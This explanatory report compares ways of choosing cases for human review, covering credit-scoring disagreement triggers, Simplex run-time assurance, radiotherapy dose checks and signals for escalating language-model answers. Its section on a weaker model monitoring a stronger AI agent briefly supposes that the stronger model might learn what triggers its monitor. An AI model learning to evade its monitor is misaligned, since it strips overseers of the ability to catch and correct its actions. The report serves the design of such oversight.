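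The credit industry sorts scores into five bands, from deep subprime to super prime. Albanesi and Vamossy divided the model's ranking into bands of the same sizes and found that 41% of people changed band. The share was 26% for people with super prime scores, 47% for subprime and 70% for near prime. The near prime figure is high partly because that band is narrow and in the middle, so a small change in rank can move someone out of it in either direction.

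Suppose a lender approves everyone rated prime or better. Combining the published shares and default rates gives a complete swap set, with outcomes for both halves:

| | Model: prime or better | Model: below prime |
|---|---|---|
| **Score: prime or better** | 53.5% of people, 2.5% defaulted | 6.4% of people, 17.2% defaulted |
| **Score: below prime** | 6.4% of people, 7.4% defaulted | 33.7% of people, 46.1% defaulted |

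The score and the model disagree on about 13% of people. The swap-ins, whom only the model would approve, defaulted less than half as often as the swap-outs, whom only the score would approve. On average, the model was the better guide in both kinds of disagreement, as the more complex method usually was for the heart-pump patients.

It is harder in lending than in medicine to say whether the model was wrong about any one person, because refusing an applicant who would have repaid can still be sensible. About 83% of the swap-outs did not default, and a simple count would treat those refusals as errors. But a lender that loses money once more than 10% of its borrowers default would be right to refuse the whole group and to accept the swap-ins.

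Approvals are simpler, because a default is clearly a bad result. If the lender follows the model but has a person review every approval that the score would have refused, it flags about 11% of approvals. Of the flagged borrowers, 7.4% default, compared with 3.0% of all the borrowers the model approves. The flagged group includes 26% of the defaults, about 2.4 times as many as a random draw of the same size would. But an underwriter would read about 14 files for each borrower who went on to default, and nothing in most of those files would identify that borrower.

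The score also has some information that the model doesn't fully use. Among people whom the model rated prime, it predicted that 6.0% of those with near prime scores would default, and 7.4% did. For those with super prime scores, it predicted 2.4%, and 2.0% did. The model's largest error was for people whom it rated subprime and the score rated prime. It predicted that 32.7% of them would default, but 25.9% did. In each of these groups, the actual default rate was slightly closer than the model's prediction to what the score implied.

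A lender could correct this without reviewers by adjusting the model's estimate whenever the score disagrees with it. Similarly, combining the two marks on essays at ETS was more accurate than sending disagreements to a second reader.

### Who would wait for a reviewer

The score and the model disagree more often about people with low scores. By Albanesi and Vamossy's figures, 56% of people with scores below prime change band, compared with 31% of people with prime scores or better. The difference would be smaller for a trigger based only on approval and refusal, which would flag 16% of people with scores below prime and 11% of the rest.

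One reason is that the score does much worse on people with little or poor information in their files, while the model does almost as well on them as on others. Albanesi and Vamossy call a file *thin* if it goes back less than ten years or contains fewer than three kinds of credit. Thin files and past missed payments are much more common in some groups:

| | Thin file | Behind on a payment |
|---|---|---|
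| Lowest-income fifth | 93% | 36% |
| Everyone else | 39% | 13% |
| Under 30 | 89% | 20% |
| 30 or over | 39% | 17% |
| Mostly Black or Hispanic areas | 64% | 27% |
| Other areas | 47% | 16% |

The two systems also appear to weigh the same facts differently. The length of a person's credit history accounts for about 15% of the variation in the score, according to the scoring companies, but only 8% of the variation in the model's rankings. For the amount owed, the figures are 30% and 49%. The companies and the researchers may calculate these shares differently, but the difference in weights would explain why a young person with a short, clean record does better with the model.

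People on low incomes gained most from the model. They moved up by an average of 4.5 places in a ranking from 1 to 100, or about 25 points on the credit score. Those who went on to repay moved up by about six places, and those who defaulted ended up about seven places below them. People under 30 gained about two places. For the lowest-income fifth, the model's AUROC was 0.855, compared with 0.735 for the credit score.

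The results for race are mixed. People in mostly Black or Hispanic areas gained one place on average, but in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, Black and Hispanic borrowers lost one place. Albanesi and Vamossy think this is because having a mortgage raises a person's credit score more than their rank in the model. They also discuss a study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, in which replacing a simpler model with a more flexible one left Black and Hispanic borrowers worse off relative to White and Asian borrowers.

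None of these studies reports how many people in each group a trigger would flag, but the pattern suggests that it would most often flag people with thin files, who include many of the people the better model helps. A young applicant with a short record who would otherwise get the loan at once would have to wait for an underwriter, who might side with the familiar score and refuse. People with low scores already have trouble getting credit. After adjusting for age and area, about 17% of people with subprime scores who applied for a credit card soon had a new one, compared with 34% of people with prime scores.

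How much a review burdens the applicant depends on the direction of the disagreement. When the model approves someone the score would refuse, a review can only delay the loan or take it away. When the model refuses someone the score would approve, a review gives the applicant a second chance and little to lose, since they would otherwise be refused. At Upstart, applicants in this second group tended to be older and have longer credit histories, and they were less likely to have a college degree. A lender that reviewed only refusals would help them without slowing down anyone the model had approved, but no one would check the risky approvals, where the lender loses money.

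People without a credit score need a separate policy, because the rule gives no answer for them. Of 258 million US adults, 7 million have no credit record and another 25 million have a file too thin to score, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025). A model that uses other data may still be able to assess them. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, found that records from a delivery app predicted repayment among such people at a Mexican lender. If a lender treats a missing score as a refusal, it will flag every unscored applicant the model approves. If it treats a missing score as agreement, it will flag none of them, even though it has the least experience with these applicants. Reviewing a random sample of them would be more sensible than either.

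Whatever the policy, a lender should record how often it flags applicants in each group and how long those flagged applicants wait. An average wait across all applicants would hide a long wait for the few it flags.

### Repayments that no one sees

A lender can't normally fill in all four cells of the table above from its own records. If the score has been deciding who gets a loan, the lender knows whether the swap-outs and the applicants both systems would approve repaid. It doesn't know whether the swap-ins would have repaid, because it refused them. If the model decides, the lender learns whether the swap-ins repay but has no outcomes for the swap-outs. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because past decisions selected which cases have a known outcome.

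Outcomes are therefore always missing for half of the swap set and for everyone both systems would refuse. In the example, a lender that used the score would discover that 17.2% of the swap-outs defaulted, which is a good reason to stop lending to them. But it wouldn't discover that only 7.4% of the swap-ins would have defaulted, which is the main argument for the new model. Any claim that a new model will reduce bad loans from 8.3% to 4.9% has to include an estimate for people who never got a loan.

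Human review leaves the lender with more missing outcomes, because among the flagged applicants it sees repayments only from those the underwriter approved. If the underwriter refuses an applicant whom the model had approved, the lender can't find out whether the underwriter or the model was right.

Selection can also make a good rule look useless. In the Upstart data, borrowers with scores of 620 and 660 were equally likely to fall behind on their loans, and the score's AUROC was only 0.54. Yet among applicants whom Upstart had refused, those with a score of 700 were about five percentage points less likely to default on a credit card than those with a score of 620. Albanesi and Vamossy found an AUROC of 0.856 for a similar score in the general population. They predicted a different outcome for a much wider range of people, but selection probably also explains part of the gap. Upstart accepted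 people with low scores only if other facts about them were reassuring, so the low scorers among its borrowers were unusually good risks. A lender that tested the score only on these loans might decide it was worthless as a check and drop it.

Lenders have several ways to estimate the missing outcomes:

Di Maggio and colleagues used loans from other lenders to study applicants whom Upstart refused but the traditional model would have approved. Credit reports from the next three months showed which of them got a personal loan elsewhere. About a year after the application, these borrowers had done worse than people whom Upstart had funded, for instance by defaulting more often on their credit cards. This held at both high and low credit scores, which suggests that Upstart's model had found real risks that the score missed.

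However, this covers only people whom another lender accepted, and they may have paid a higher rate. It also shows only that they did worse than Upstart's own borrowers, not that a lender would have lost money on them. Albanesi and Vamossy's method has a milder version of the same problem. They counted defaults on any debt from any lender, but a person who can't get a loan anywhere has no debt to default on.

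Lenders can estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at similar people who got loans, a method they call *reject inference*. It works if refused and approved applicants with the same facts on file are alike in every other way that affects repayment, so it fails when a loan officer refused someone for a reason that isn't in the file. It also helps little with kinds of applicant the lender has never approved, and a new model is often meant to find good borrowers among them.

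Upstart automatically refused anyone whose debt payments exceeded 50% of income. Applicants just either side of this cut-off, at 49% and 51%, should be much alike, so any difference in their outcomes shows the effect of getting a loan. Among applicants with scores below 660, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that being funded reduced the chance of a credit card default by about 20 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 40 points. When they instead matched funded and refused applicants on their recorded characteristics, the estimated reduction was only 1.2 points.

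If the effect is real, it also makes the comparison with other lenders' loans less reliable. Being refused may itself push someone into default. A lender that later sees the default will think it was right to refuse, even if the applicant would have repaid if approved.

Lending to a random sample is the most reliable method, because the lender sees whether the borrowers repay. With the rates in the example, lending to 1,000 randomly chosen swap-ins would produce about 74 defaults and measure the group's default rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Lending to 1,000 people whom both systems would refuse would produce about 460 defaults. Few lenders would accept that many, and the loans would be hard to justify to the borrowers. Even the more affordable test on swap-ins takes two years, by which time the lender may have changed its model again.

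A random sample of swap-ins is therefore a reasonable investment for a lender considering a disagreement trigger. The lender will probably have to rely on rough estimates for the people whom both the score and the model refuse, so it can't know how many of them would be good borrowers.

### What bank supervisors have asked for

The 2011 guidance on benchmarks described in the opening section is known as SR 11-7. Its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), mentions benchmarking only as something banks can do. The full text, published in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says that discrepancies from a benchmark "should trigger investigation".

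The regulators wanted banks to use this comparison to investigate the model, although it resembles a disagreement trigger. A bank was supposed to find out how large the differences were, where they came from and whether they were within the expected range, and then revise the model if necessary. In its advice on comparing forecasts with outcomes, the guidance states that the aim is to test the model and "not individual forecast values". It did not tell banks to hold a customer's loan until someone had resolved a discrepancy.

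The regulators treated overrides the same way. When staff depart from a model's output, the bank should record why and track the results. If overrides are frequent or keep improving on the model, the model probably needs rebuilding.

The 2026 replacement from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, SR 26-2, is much less demanding. It mentions benchmarking against other models only in passing, as an option that may be more practical than examining a model's theory. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Banks must decide which controls to put on generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications can't cite this guidance as a reason for or against running a simple rule alongside it.

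The new guidance still asks banks to consider the combined risk from models that depend on the same data, assumptions or methods, because one fault could affect all of them at once. A scorecard and a machine-learning model that both use the same credit bureau's files fit that description.

The CFPB's dealings with Upstart are another example of checking a model as a whole. The traditional model in the Upstart study exists because the CFPB wanted a comparison with Upstart's model. In 2017 the CFPB compared the two models' approval rates and interest rates and issued a *no-action letter*, meaning that it did not plan to take action over Upstart's use of its model. It stressed that the letter was not an endorsement. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of variables. The CFPB needed time to study them, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could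 change its model without waiting.

Checking a model across many cases finds different problems from escalating single cases. Albanesi and Vamossy's model overestimated risk by about seven percentage points for people it rated subprime and the credit score rated prime. A few hundred outcomes would be enough to reveal this error. An underwriter who examined the same people one at a time would probably never notice it, because a 33% risk and a 26% risk look much the same in a single file. The remedy is to correct the model, which helps everyone in the group, including applicants whom no reviewer would have reached.

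Escalating a single case makes more sense when a person can find information that neither the rule nor the model had. An underwriter might discover that the credit report includes someone else's debt, that a missed payment was the bank's mistake, or that an applicant's stated income is false. Rereading the credit report is unlikely to reveal any of these. A lender that escalates disagreements should therefore give its underwriters time to ask for a payslip or call an employer, and should record whether the new evidence changed the decision. Those records are available within days, whereas repayment data takes years to collect and doesn't exist for applicants who were refused.

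## Simple checkers in safety engineering and AI monitoring

In the hospital and lending examples, the trigger compared the rule's and the model's answers to the same question. Engineers who build aircraft and robots often use the simple system for an easier task. It checks whether the aircraft or robot could still reach a safe state after the complex system's next action, without having to work out which action is best.

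### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. The engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is verified. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete anything. A simple check, which does no sorting itself, then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always right, however bad the fast program is.

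Nobody can confirm that a steering command is correct just by looking at it, but Sha points out that an aircraft can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if the aircraft will still be within its stability margin afterwards. The *Simplex architecture* applies this idea with three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A high-assurance controller is less capable, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module chooses between the two controllers.

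The choice depends on which states are *recoverable*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller could take over and keep the machine safe from then on. A car heading towards a wall five metres away at motorway speed is not in a recoverable state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

In each control cycle, both controllers receive the sensor data and compute a command, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes for drones. The decision module predicts the state the complex controller's command would put the machine in. The command goes ahead if that state is recoverable; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

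In a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a parked lorry 15 metres away. Its complex controller has failed to detect the lorry and keeps accelerating at 2 m/s². The simple controller brakes at 5 m/s² whenever something is ahead. Ten times a second, the decision module calculates how far the shuttle would travel if it accelerated for one more cycle and then braked to a halt.

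| Cycle | Speed (m/s) | Distance to lorry (m) | Room needed (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 15.00 | 11.41 | accelerate |
| 2 | 10.2 | 13.99 | 11.85 | accelerate |
| 3 | 10.4 | 12.96 | 12.29 | accelerate |
| 4 | 10.6 | 11.91 | 12.73 | brake |

The shuttle stopped 67 cm short of the lorry. The two controllers disagreed in all four cycles, so a trigger that compared their commands would have fired every time. It would also have fired whenever the shuttle followed another vehicle at a safe distance. The decision module intervened only once, when intervention was necessary.

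The result depends on how accurate the engineers' figures are. If they assume braking of only 4 m/s², the simple controller takes over two cycles earlier, which is safe but slows the shuttle. If they assume 6 m/s², it takes over one cycle later and the shuttle hits the lorry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty with Simplex, because the switching logic has to be safe without giving up too much performance. The decision module and the simple controller must also run in every cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If an operating system crash stops either of them, the guarantee no longer holds.

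Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. Developers normally have to show that aircraft software is safe before anyone flies with it, which is very hard for a neural network. The standards body ASTM offers another way in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), numbered F3269, which explains how the developer of an unmanned aircraft can show regulators that a run-time assurance system keeps a complex function within safe bounds. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods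 to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extends this to aircraft in general. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 version to machine learning. Its approach tolerates surprising behavior from a learned component as long as that behavior can't affect safety.

The backup can be very crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The system times the manoeuvre by checking whether the aircraft can still clear the ground, which doesn't require information about where the pilot is going.

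Engineers may not even have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

None of these systems leaves the decision to a person, because a reviewer could hardly make it in a tenth of a second. When there is more time, an organisation can use the same kind of test to choose cases for review.

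### Second calculations in radiotherapy

The closest working match to a disagreement trigger is in radiotherapy for cancer. Planning software sets the direction and duration of each beam and predicts the dose to the tumour and surrounding organs. A second program recalculates the dose. If the two results differ by more than an *action level*, a medical physicist investigates. Hospitals have used second calculations since the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*. They don't always wait for the check before starting treatment. University of Toledo Medical Center's *Dose Calculation Check by Second Individual, Physics* (2025) requires it before a patient's second treatment, so the first can go ahead without it.

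In 2021, Task Group 219 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended action levels for the more complex treatments. The table combines figures from *Beam model development and clinical experience with RadCalc* (Jelen, Moutrie and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation of an independent dose calculation software* (Dias, Avelino and colleagues).

| | Single beam | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|
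| Even dose, uniform material | 5% | 3% |
| Even dose, varied tissue | 7% | 5% |
| Steeply changing dose, uniform material | 7% | 5% |
| Steeply changing dose, varied tissue | 10% | 7% |

The permitted discrepancy in radiotherapy dose is larger where the dose is harder to calculate, such as at the edge of a tumour or near bone. It is smaller for whole plans because the discrepancies of single beams partly cancel out. A lender or hospital could likewise allow larger gaps for the kinds of case on which its rule and model normally differ.

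Recalculation can catch large errors well. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) tests hospitals by having them irradiate a dummy head and neck. In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, Kry used 337 of these tests to compare recalculation with the hospitals' own checks, which measure the radiation directly. Only 18 tests failed. Recalculation detected 13 of them (72%), and the hospitals' checks detected one (6%). The 2019 journal version adds that neither method was good at finding modest errors. IROC recalculated the doses with its own reference data about the machines, an advantage many hospitals lack, so a mistake in a hospital's data couldn't affect both calculations.

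Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, tested a second dose calculation on 30 sound radiotherapy plans and 30 with deliberate errors. Comparing the doses to the tumour areas caught 26 of the faulty plans but also flagged nine sound ones. Comparing the two dose maps point by point flagged only one sound plan but missed 16 faulty ones.

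In practice, far fewer than half of all plans are faulty. If one in 100 were faulty, the tumour-dose test would catch about 87 of the 100 faulty plans in a set of 10,000 and raise about 2,970 false alarms, for a precision of 3%. The map comparison would catch 47 and raise 330 false alarms, for a precision of 12%. These figures are rough because they come from a sample of only 60 plans, which the researchers also used to choose the thresholds.

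### Recomputing the answer or testing its limits

A program that recalculates the dose needs to be about as accurate as the planning software. In *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient‐specific quality assurance*, Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025) ran two checking programs on the plans of 100 patients. One used a fairly simple method, and the other simulated the radiation in more detail and used data from the hospital's own machines. With an action level of 1.5% for the average dose to the tumour, the simpler program flagged 65% of the plans and the detailed one 7%. The hospital had measured the radiation for the 70 more complex plans, and all 70 had passed. Many of the simpler program's flags were therefore probably false alarms, although such measurements miss many errors.

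The hospital could reduce the simpler program's flags to 10% of plans by raising the action level to 4.5%, but a plan that was really 3% off might then pass. The less accurate the simpler program is, the larger an error has to be before it stands out from the program's own mistakes.

Jelen and colleagues improved their checker over four years at an Australian clinic. In the first nine months, their second calculation flagged the total dose in 4.2% of plans. After three software upgrades and several adjustments, it flagged 0.1%. The reduction mattered because the clinic makes a new plan at each session, and the patient has to stay on the treatment couch while someone investigates a flag. Most flags arose because staff had exported a plan wrongly or chosen a bad point for comparing doses, and few if any revealed a wrong dose.

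However, the clinic made some of these adjustments by matching the checker to the planning software. That was reasonable for prostate plans, because measurements in a test object suggested that the checker's doses were 2–3% too low. But a checker tuned to match the software will also tend to match its mistakes, and a low flag rate can't show whether this has happened. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found that 2.3% of plans failed measurement checks, and warns that a hospital with no failures may have a test that can't detect errors.

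A checker that only tests limits avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't need to compute the right answer. Sha mentions a pump that gives patients morphine when they press a button after surgery. The pump can't measure a patient's pain, but it can block any dose that would bring the total to a dangerous level. A lender could let its model decide and flag only the loans whose repayments would take more than half of the borrower's income. A limit like this can be far cruder than the model and still raise few false alarms if the model's good decisions rarely cross it.

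A limit does not catch mistakes that stay within it. The lender's limit would not catch the model wrongly refusing a reliable applicant, because a refusal involves no repayments. The shuttle's decision module would not stop the shuttle from driving safely to the wrong address.

The checker also needs access to the quantity it limits. The shuttle has sensors for speed and distance. In radiotherapy, a limit on the dose to the spinal cord would be easy to apply to the planning software's prediction, but if that prediction were wrong, the plan could pass and still injure the patient. Someone has to recalculate or measure the dose, which is why hospitals tolerate the false alarms.

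### A weaker model watching a stronger one

An AI developer can use an older, weaker model that it has tested for longer to monitor a powerful new one that it doesn't yet understand well. The weaker model reads what the stronger one does and sends anything worrying to a person. Nobody can work through the weaker model's calculations on paper, so it isn't a rule like a points score or a checklist. A developer can trust it because of its record, and perhaps also because it is less capable of causing harm.

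A weaker model that has to redo the work is in the same position as the simpler dose calculation. When a strong model repairs a fault in a company's payment software, a weaker one might write a different repair or fail to find one. Reviewers would learn little about the original repair from either result, and even two correct repairs rarely match line by line. As the strong model improves, more of the disagreements will come from the weaker model's mistakes.

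A simple checker is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a repair to payment software deleted a test, changed files unrelated to payments or sent customer data outside the company. A model too weak to write the repair can often answer these questions. Ordinary software can answer some of them more reliably, because checking a list of changed files requires no judgement. Grynets and colleagues divided the work this way in their tests of business software. A repair can pass all these checks and still charge customers the wrong amount, so the company also needs to test the software itself.

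The comparison with Simplex is limited because an engineer can calculate whether a shuttle still has room to stop, but no such formula exists for whether a company could recover from an AI agent's next action. The monitor can only estimate this, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as the stronger model, since language models share many of their errors. A stronger model might also learn what triggers the monitor.

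Stopping isn't always safe for an agent either. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. The company can make more of the agent's actions reversible, for instance by backing up the database beforehand or holding payments for a day before they go out. It can then let the agent take reversible actions on its own and have a person approve the others in advance.

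## Disagreement compared with other ways of choosing cases to review

A disagreement trigger can find far more errors than a random draw and still waste reviewers' time, because another method might find more with the same number of reviews. A fair test gives each method the same past cases and the same number of reviews, then counts how many of the model's errors it would have sent to a person. The methods differ mainly in the information they use:

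| Method | What it uses | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a rule | the rule's answer | errors the rule shares |
| The model's own confidence | the model's estimated chance of being right | errors the model is sure about |
| Repeated samples | several answers from the same model | errors it repeats every time |
| A second strong model | another model's answer or probabilities | errors both models learned |
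| A learned deferral policy | past cases that people reviewed | kinds of case nobody reviewed |
| A difficulty estimate | visible features, such as missing documents | errors on cases that look easy |
| Random audit | nothing about the case | most rare errors, but no particular kind |

### The model's own confidence

The alternative that takes the least extra work is to review the cases the model is least sure about. Under Chow's reject rule, a 1970 result in pattern recognition, a person should review a case when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review. If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20, people should review every decision with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

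That calculation assumes a reviewer who is always right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version for reviewers who make mistakes. The cut-off is 1 minus the reviewer's error rate, minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the cut-off in the example falls from 98% to 93%. A decision that is 95% likely to be right then has an expected cost of $50 if it stands and $70 if it is reviewed, made up of $20 for the review and $50 for the reviewer's possible mistake.

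These calculations work only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the Swedish heart study, confidence picked out far more of the blocked arteries that the model had missed than the ST-elevation rule did. At Argonne, however, the AI agent's stated confidence was no help.

An organisation can also let a language model decide when to ask for help, but *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models' implicit thresholds for doing so vary widely and unpredictably. The thresholds of two Qwen models of different sizes differed by 25 percentage points, and those of two small GPT-5 models differed by 38. Telling the models what errors and escalations cost, and letting them reason for longer, brought their decisions close to the best possible.

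Disagreement among several models was a worse signal than confidence in a simulation by Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), reported in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*. An ensemble of 3 to 50 models assessed each case, and reviewers could see 10% of the cases. One queue began with the cases where the average prediction was least certain, and the other with the cases where the models disagreed most. The disagreement queue caught fewer errors in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

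Ordering a review queue by disagreement alone ignores how uncertain each model is. If two models both give "yes" a 50% chance, they agree perfectly, but either answer is equally likely. If one gives "yes" 70% and the other gives it 99%, they disagree, but both favour "yes" and that answer is probably right. A queue ordered by disagreement puts the second case first. The uncertainty of the average prediction includes both the disagreement and each model's own uncertainty.

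Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, found the opposite in aircraft repairs, aviation safety reports and vehicle recalls, where different people write separate records of the same case. In an exploratory analysis, disagreement between records caught more errors than low confidence at every review budget from 1% to 30% of cases. A customer's complaint and a technician's diagnosis contain different facts, whereas in each simulated case the same ambiguity affected all the simulated models. This difference suggests that a rule is more useful as a check if it uses information the model lacks.

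The evidence from the repairs is weak, though. The researchers examined 168 repairs counted as misclassified and attributed 126 to a mismatch between the written records and the parts data used as the correct answer. Some of those repairs may therefore have been classified correctly, and the parts data may have been wrong.

### A second model's surprise

Selecting cases for review by low model confidence misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried to catch these errors by measuring how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second language model. In their example, the first model answers "1942" when asked when the US entered the Second World War. The second model processes the question and this answer, and returns the probability it would have given to each word or part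 of a word in the answer, without writing an answer of its own.

The measure, called *cross-model perplexity*, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has two parts, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If both probabilities are 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the second model's surprise ranked wrong answers above right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of models, the first model's uncertainty was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while the second model's surprise reached 0.90.

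The advantage depended on the task. The table gives mean AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first:

| Test | First model's uncertainty | Ten samples from the first model | Second model's surprise | Whether the two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
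| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Checking whether the two answers differed did best on three of the four tests and came a close second on the other. Gorbett and Jana recommend the surprise measure because it takes less computation, since the second model doesn't have to write an answer. A points score takes almost no computation, so the last column is the closest to a disagreement trigger.

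However, the researchers tested only second models that were at least as accurate as the first. On GSM8K, the best second model was right 90% of the time, and two wrong answers seldom match because the answers are numbers. A yes-or-no rule that is less accurate than the model lacks both advantages. Weak checkers did poorly even when they were more accurate than the model they checked. On MMLU, the surprise of a model that got 43% of questions right predicted the errors of one that got 24% right with an AUROC of only 0.56.

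### Beating a free estimate of difficulty

A signal can look impressive just because it picks out the hard cases. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan found this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies when a small language model should pass a question to a larger one. Their signal is a simple version of *semantic entropy*. The small model answers the same question ten times, a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score rises as the answers spread more widely across groups. Ten matching answers score 0, a split of seven and three scores about 0.27, and ten different answers score 1.

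On made-up arithmetic problems, the signal predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. The researchers then scored each problem by its number of digits multiplied by its number of operations, which a short program can calculate. This score reached AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830, so drawing ten samples gave little or no advantage over measuring the problem's size.

The signal also worked on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.649 for difficulty. This was a demanding test because the researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculations in the official solution, which nobody would have when a question arrives. Forwarding the 37% of questions with the highest scores raised accuracy from 37% to 50%, while forwarding the same number at random would have raised it to 41%.

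A disagreement trigger should have to pass the same test. In the earlier example of hard and easy cases, the rule and the model erred independently within each group:

| | Cases | Model wrong | Flagged by disagreement | Model wrong when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 20% |
| Easy | 8,000 | 1.25% | 588 | 16% |

The trigger flags 1,588 cases, and reviewing them finds about 294 errors. If a clerk can tell which cases are hard, perhaps because documents are missing, reviewing 1,588 hard cases chosen at random, without using the rule, would find about 318 errors.

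The rule is wrong on half of the hard cases, so its disagreement with the model there doesn't help identify the model's errors. On easy cases, disagreement raises the chance that the model is wrong from 1.25% to 16%. A team that reviewed every hard case, plus the easy cases where the rule and model disagree, would read 2,588 files and find about 494 of the model's 500 errors. In this example, the rule is worth running only on the easy cases.

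An organisation can use its own past cases to check whether disagreement helps predict model errors beyond what case difficulty already predicts. It can group the cases by a measure of difficulty it already has, such as the number of missing entries or how rare that type of case is, and then compare the model's error rates within each group when the rule disagrees and when it agrees. If the error rates are about the same in every group, the organisation can drop the rule and rank cases by difficulty. The check needs many cases. Pishehvar and colleagues' first pilot had only 15 problems and gave an AUROC of 0.93, which later runs on 96 problems did not match.

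### Whether a review would help

An organisation choosing cases to review needs to predict where the reviewer would correct the model, as well as where the model is wrong, because the reviewer may get some of the same cases wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore test separately how well signals predict that a small model is wrong and that escalating to a larger model would help. On GSM8K, the small model was wrong on 63% of questions, and the larger model answered just under a third of those correctly. One signal had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting the small model's errors and 0.734 for predicting which questions the larger model would correct.

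Escalating to a larger model helps most with questions of medium difficulty, since both models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. Ranking by difficulty can put questions that neither model can answer first. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and places, both models failed on 72% of questions in a trial run. Looking up the facts would have been better than asking a larger model that didn't know them either. Similarly, reviewing all the hard cases in the example above makes sense only if reviewers can settle them.

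Researchers on *learning to defer* try to predict this benefit directly. They collect past cases with the model's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer, and train a program to recognise where the person would do better. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, study a similar setting, where a weak model can pass questions to a strong one. They show that the best policy ranks cases by how much more likely the strong model is to be right. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and a reviewer has 65%, a review gains five percentage points. If the model has 80% and the reviewer 99%, it gains 19. Ranking by the model's low confidence would put the first case ahead for review.

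A learned policy needs records of what reviewers found, and these are incomplete because an organisation that accepts the model's answer without review gets no feedback on whether it was right (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026). A separate program trained to predict errors may not improve on the model's own confidence. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), the models' confidence did better in 35 of 54 comparisons and the trained predictor in 17, with two ties.

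Noorani and colleagues also estimate the benefit without knowing the right answers. They take the chance that the strong model would contradict the weak one's answer and subtract the chance that it would contradict itself if asked again. If the strong model would contradict the weak one 60% of the time and itself 50% of the time, the score is only 10 points, because the strong model is nearly guessing. If the figures are 50% and 10%, the score is 40 points. At equal budgets, this score usually beat disagreement alone, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of two tests with AI agents.

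A simple rule always gives the same answer for the same case, even if the rule is unreliable, so this correction can't show when to distrust it. But an organisation can apply the idea to its reviewers by having two of them judge a sample of flagged cases separately. If they often disagree, sending such cases to one person won't settle much.

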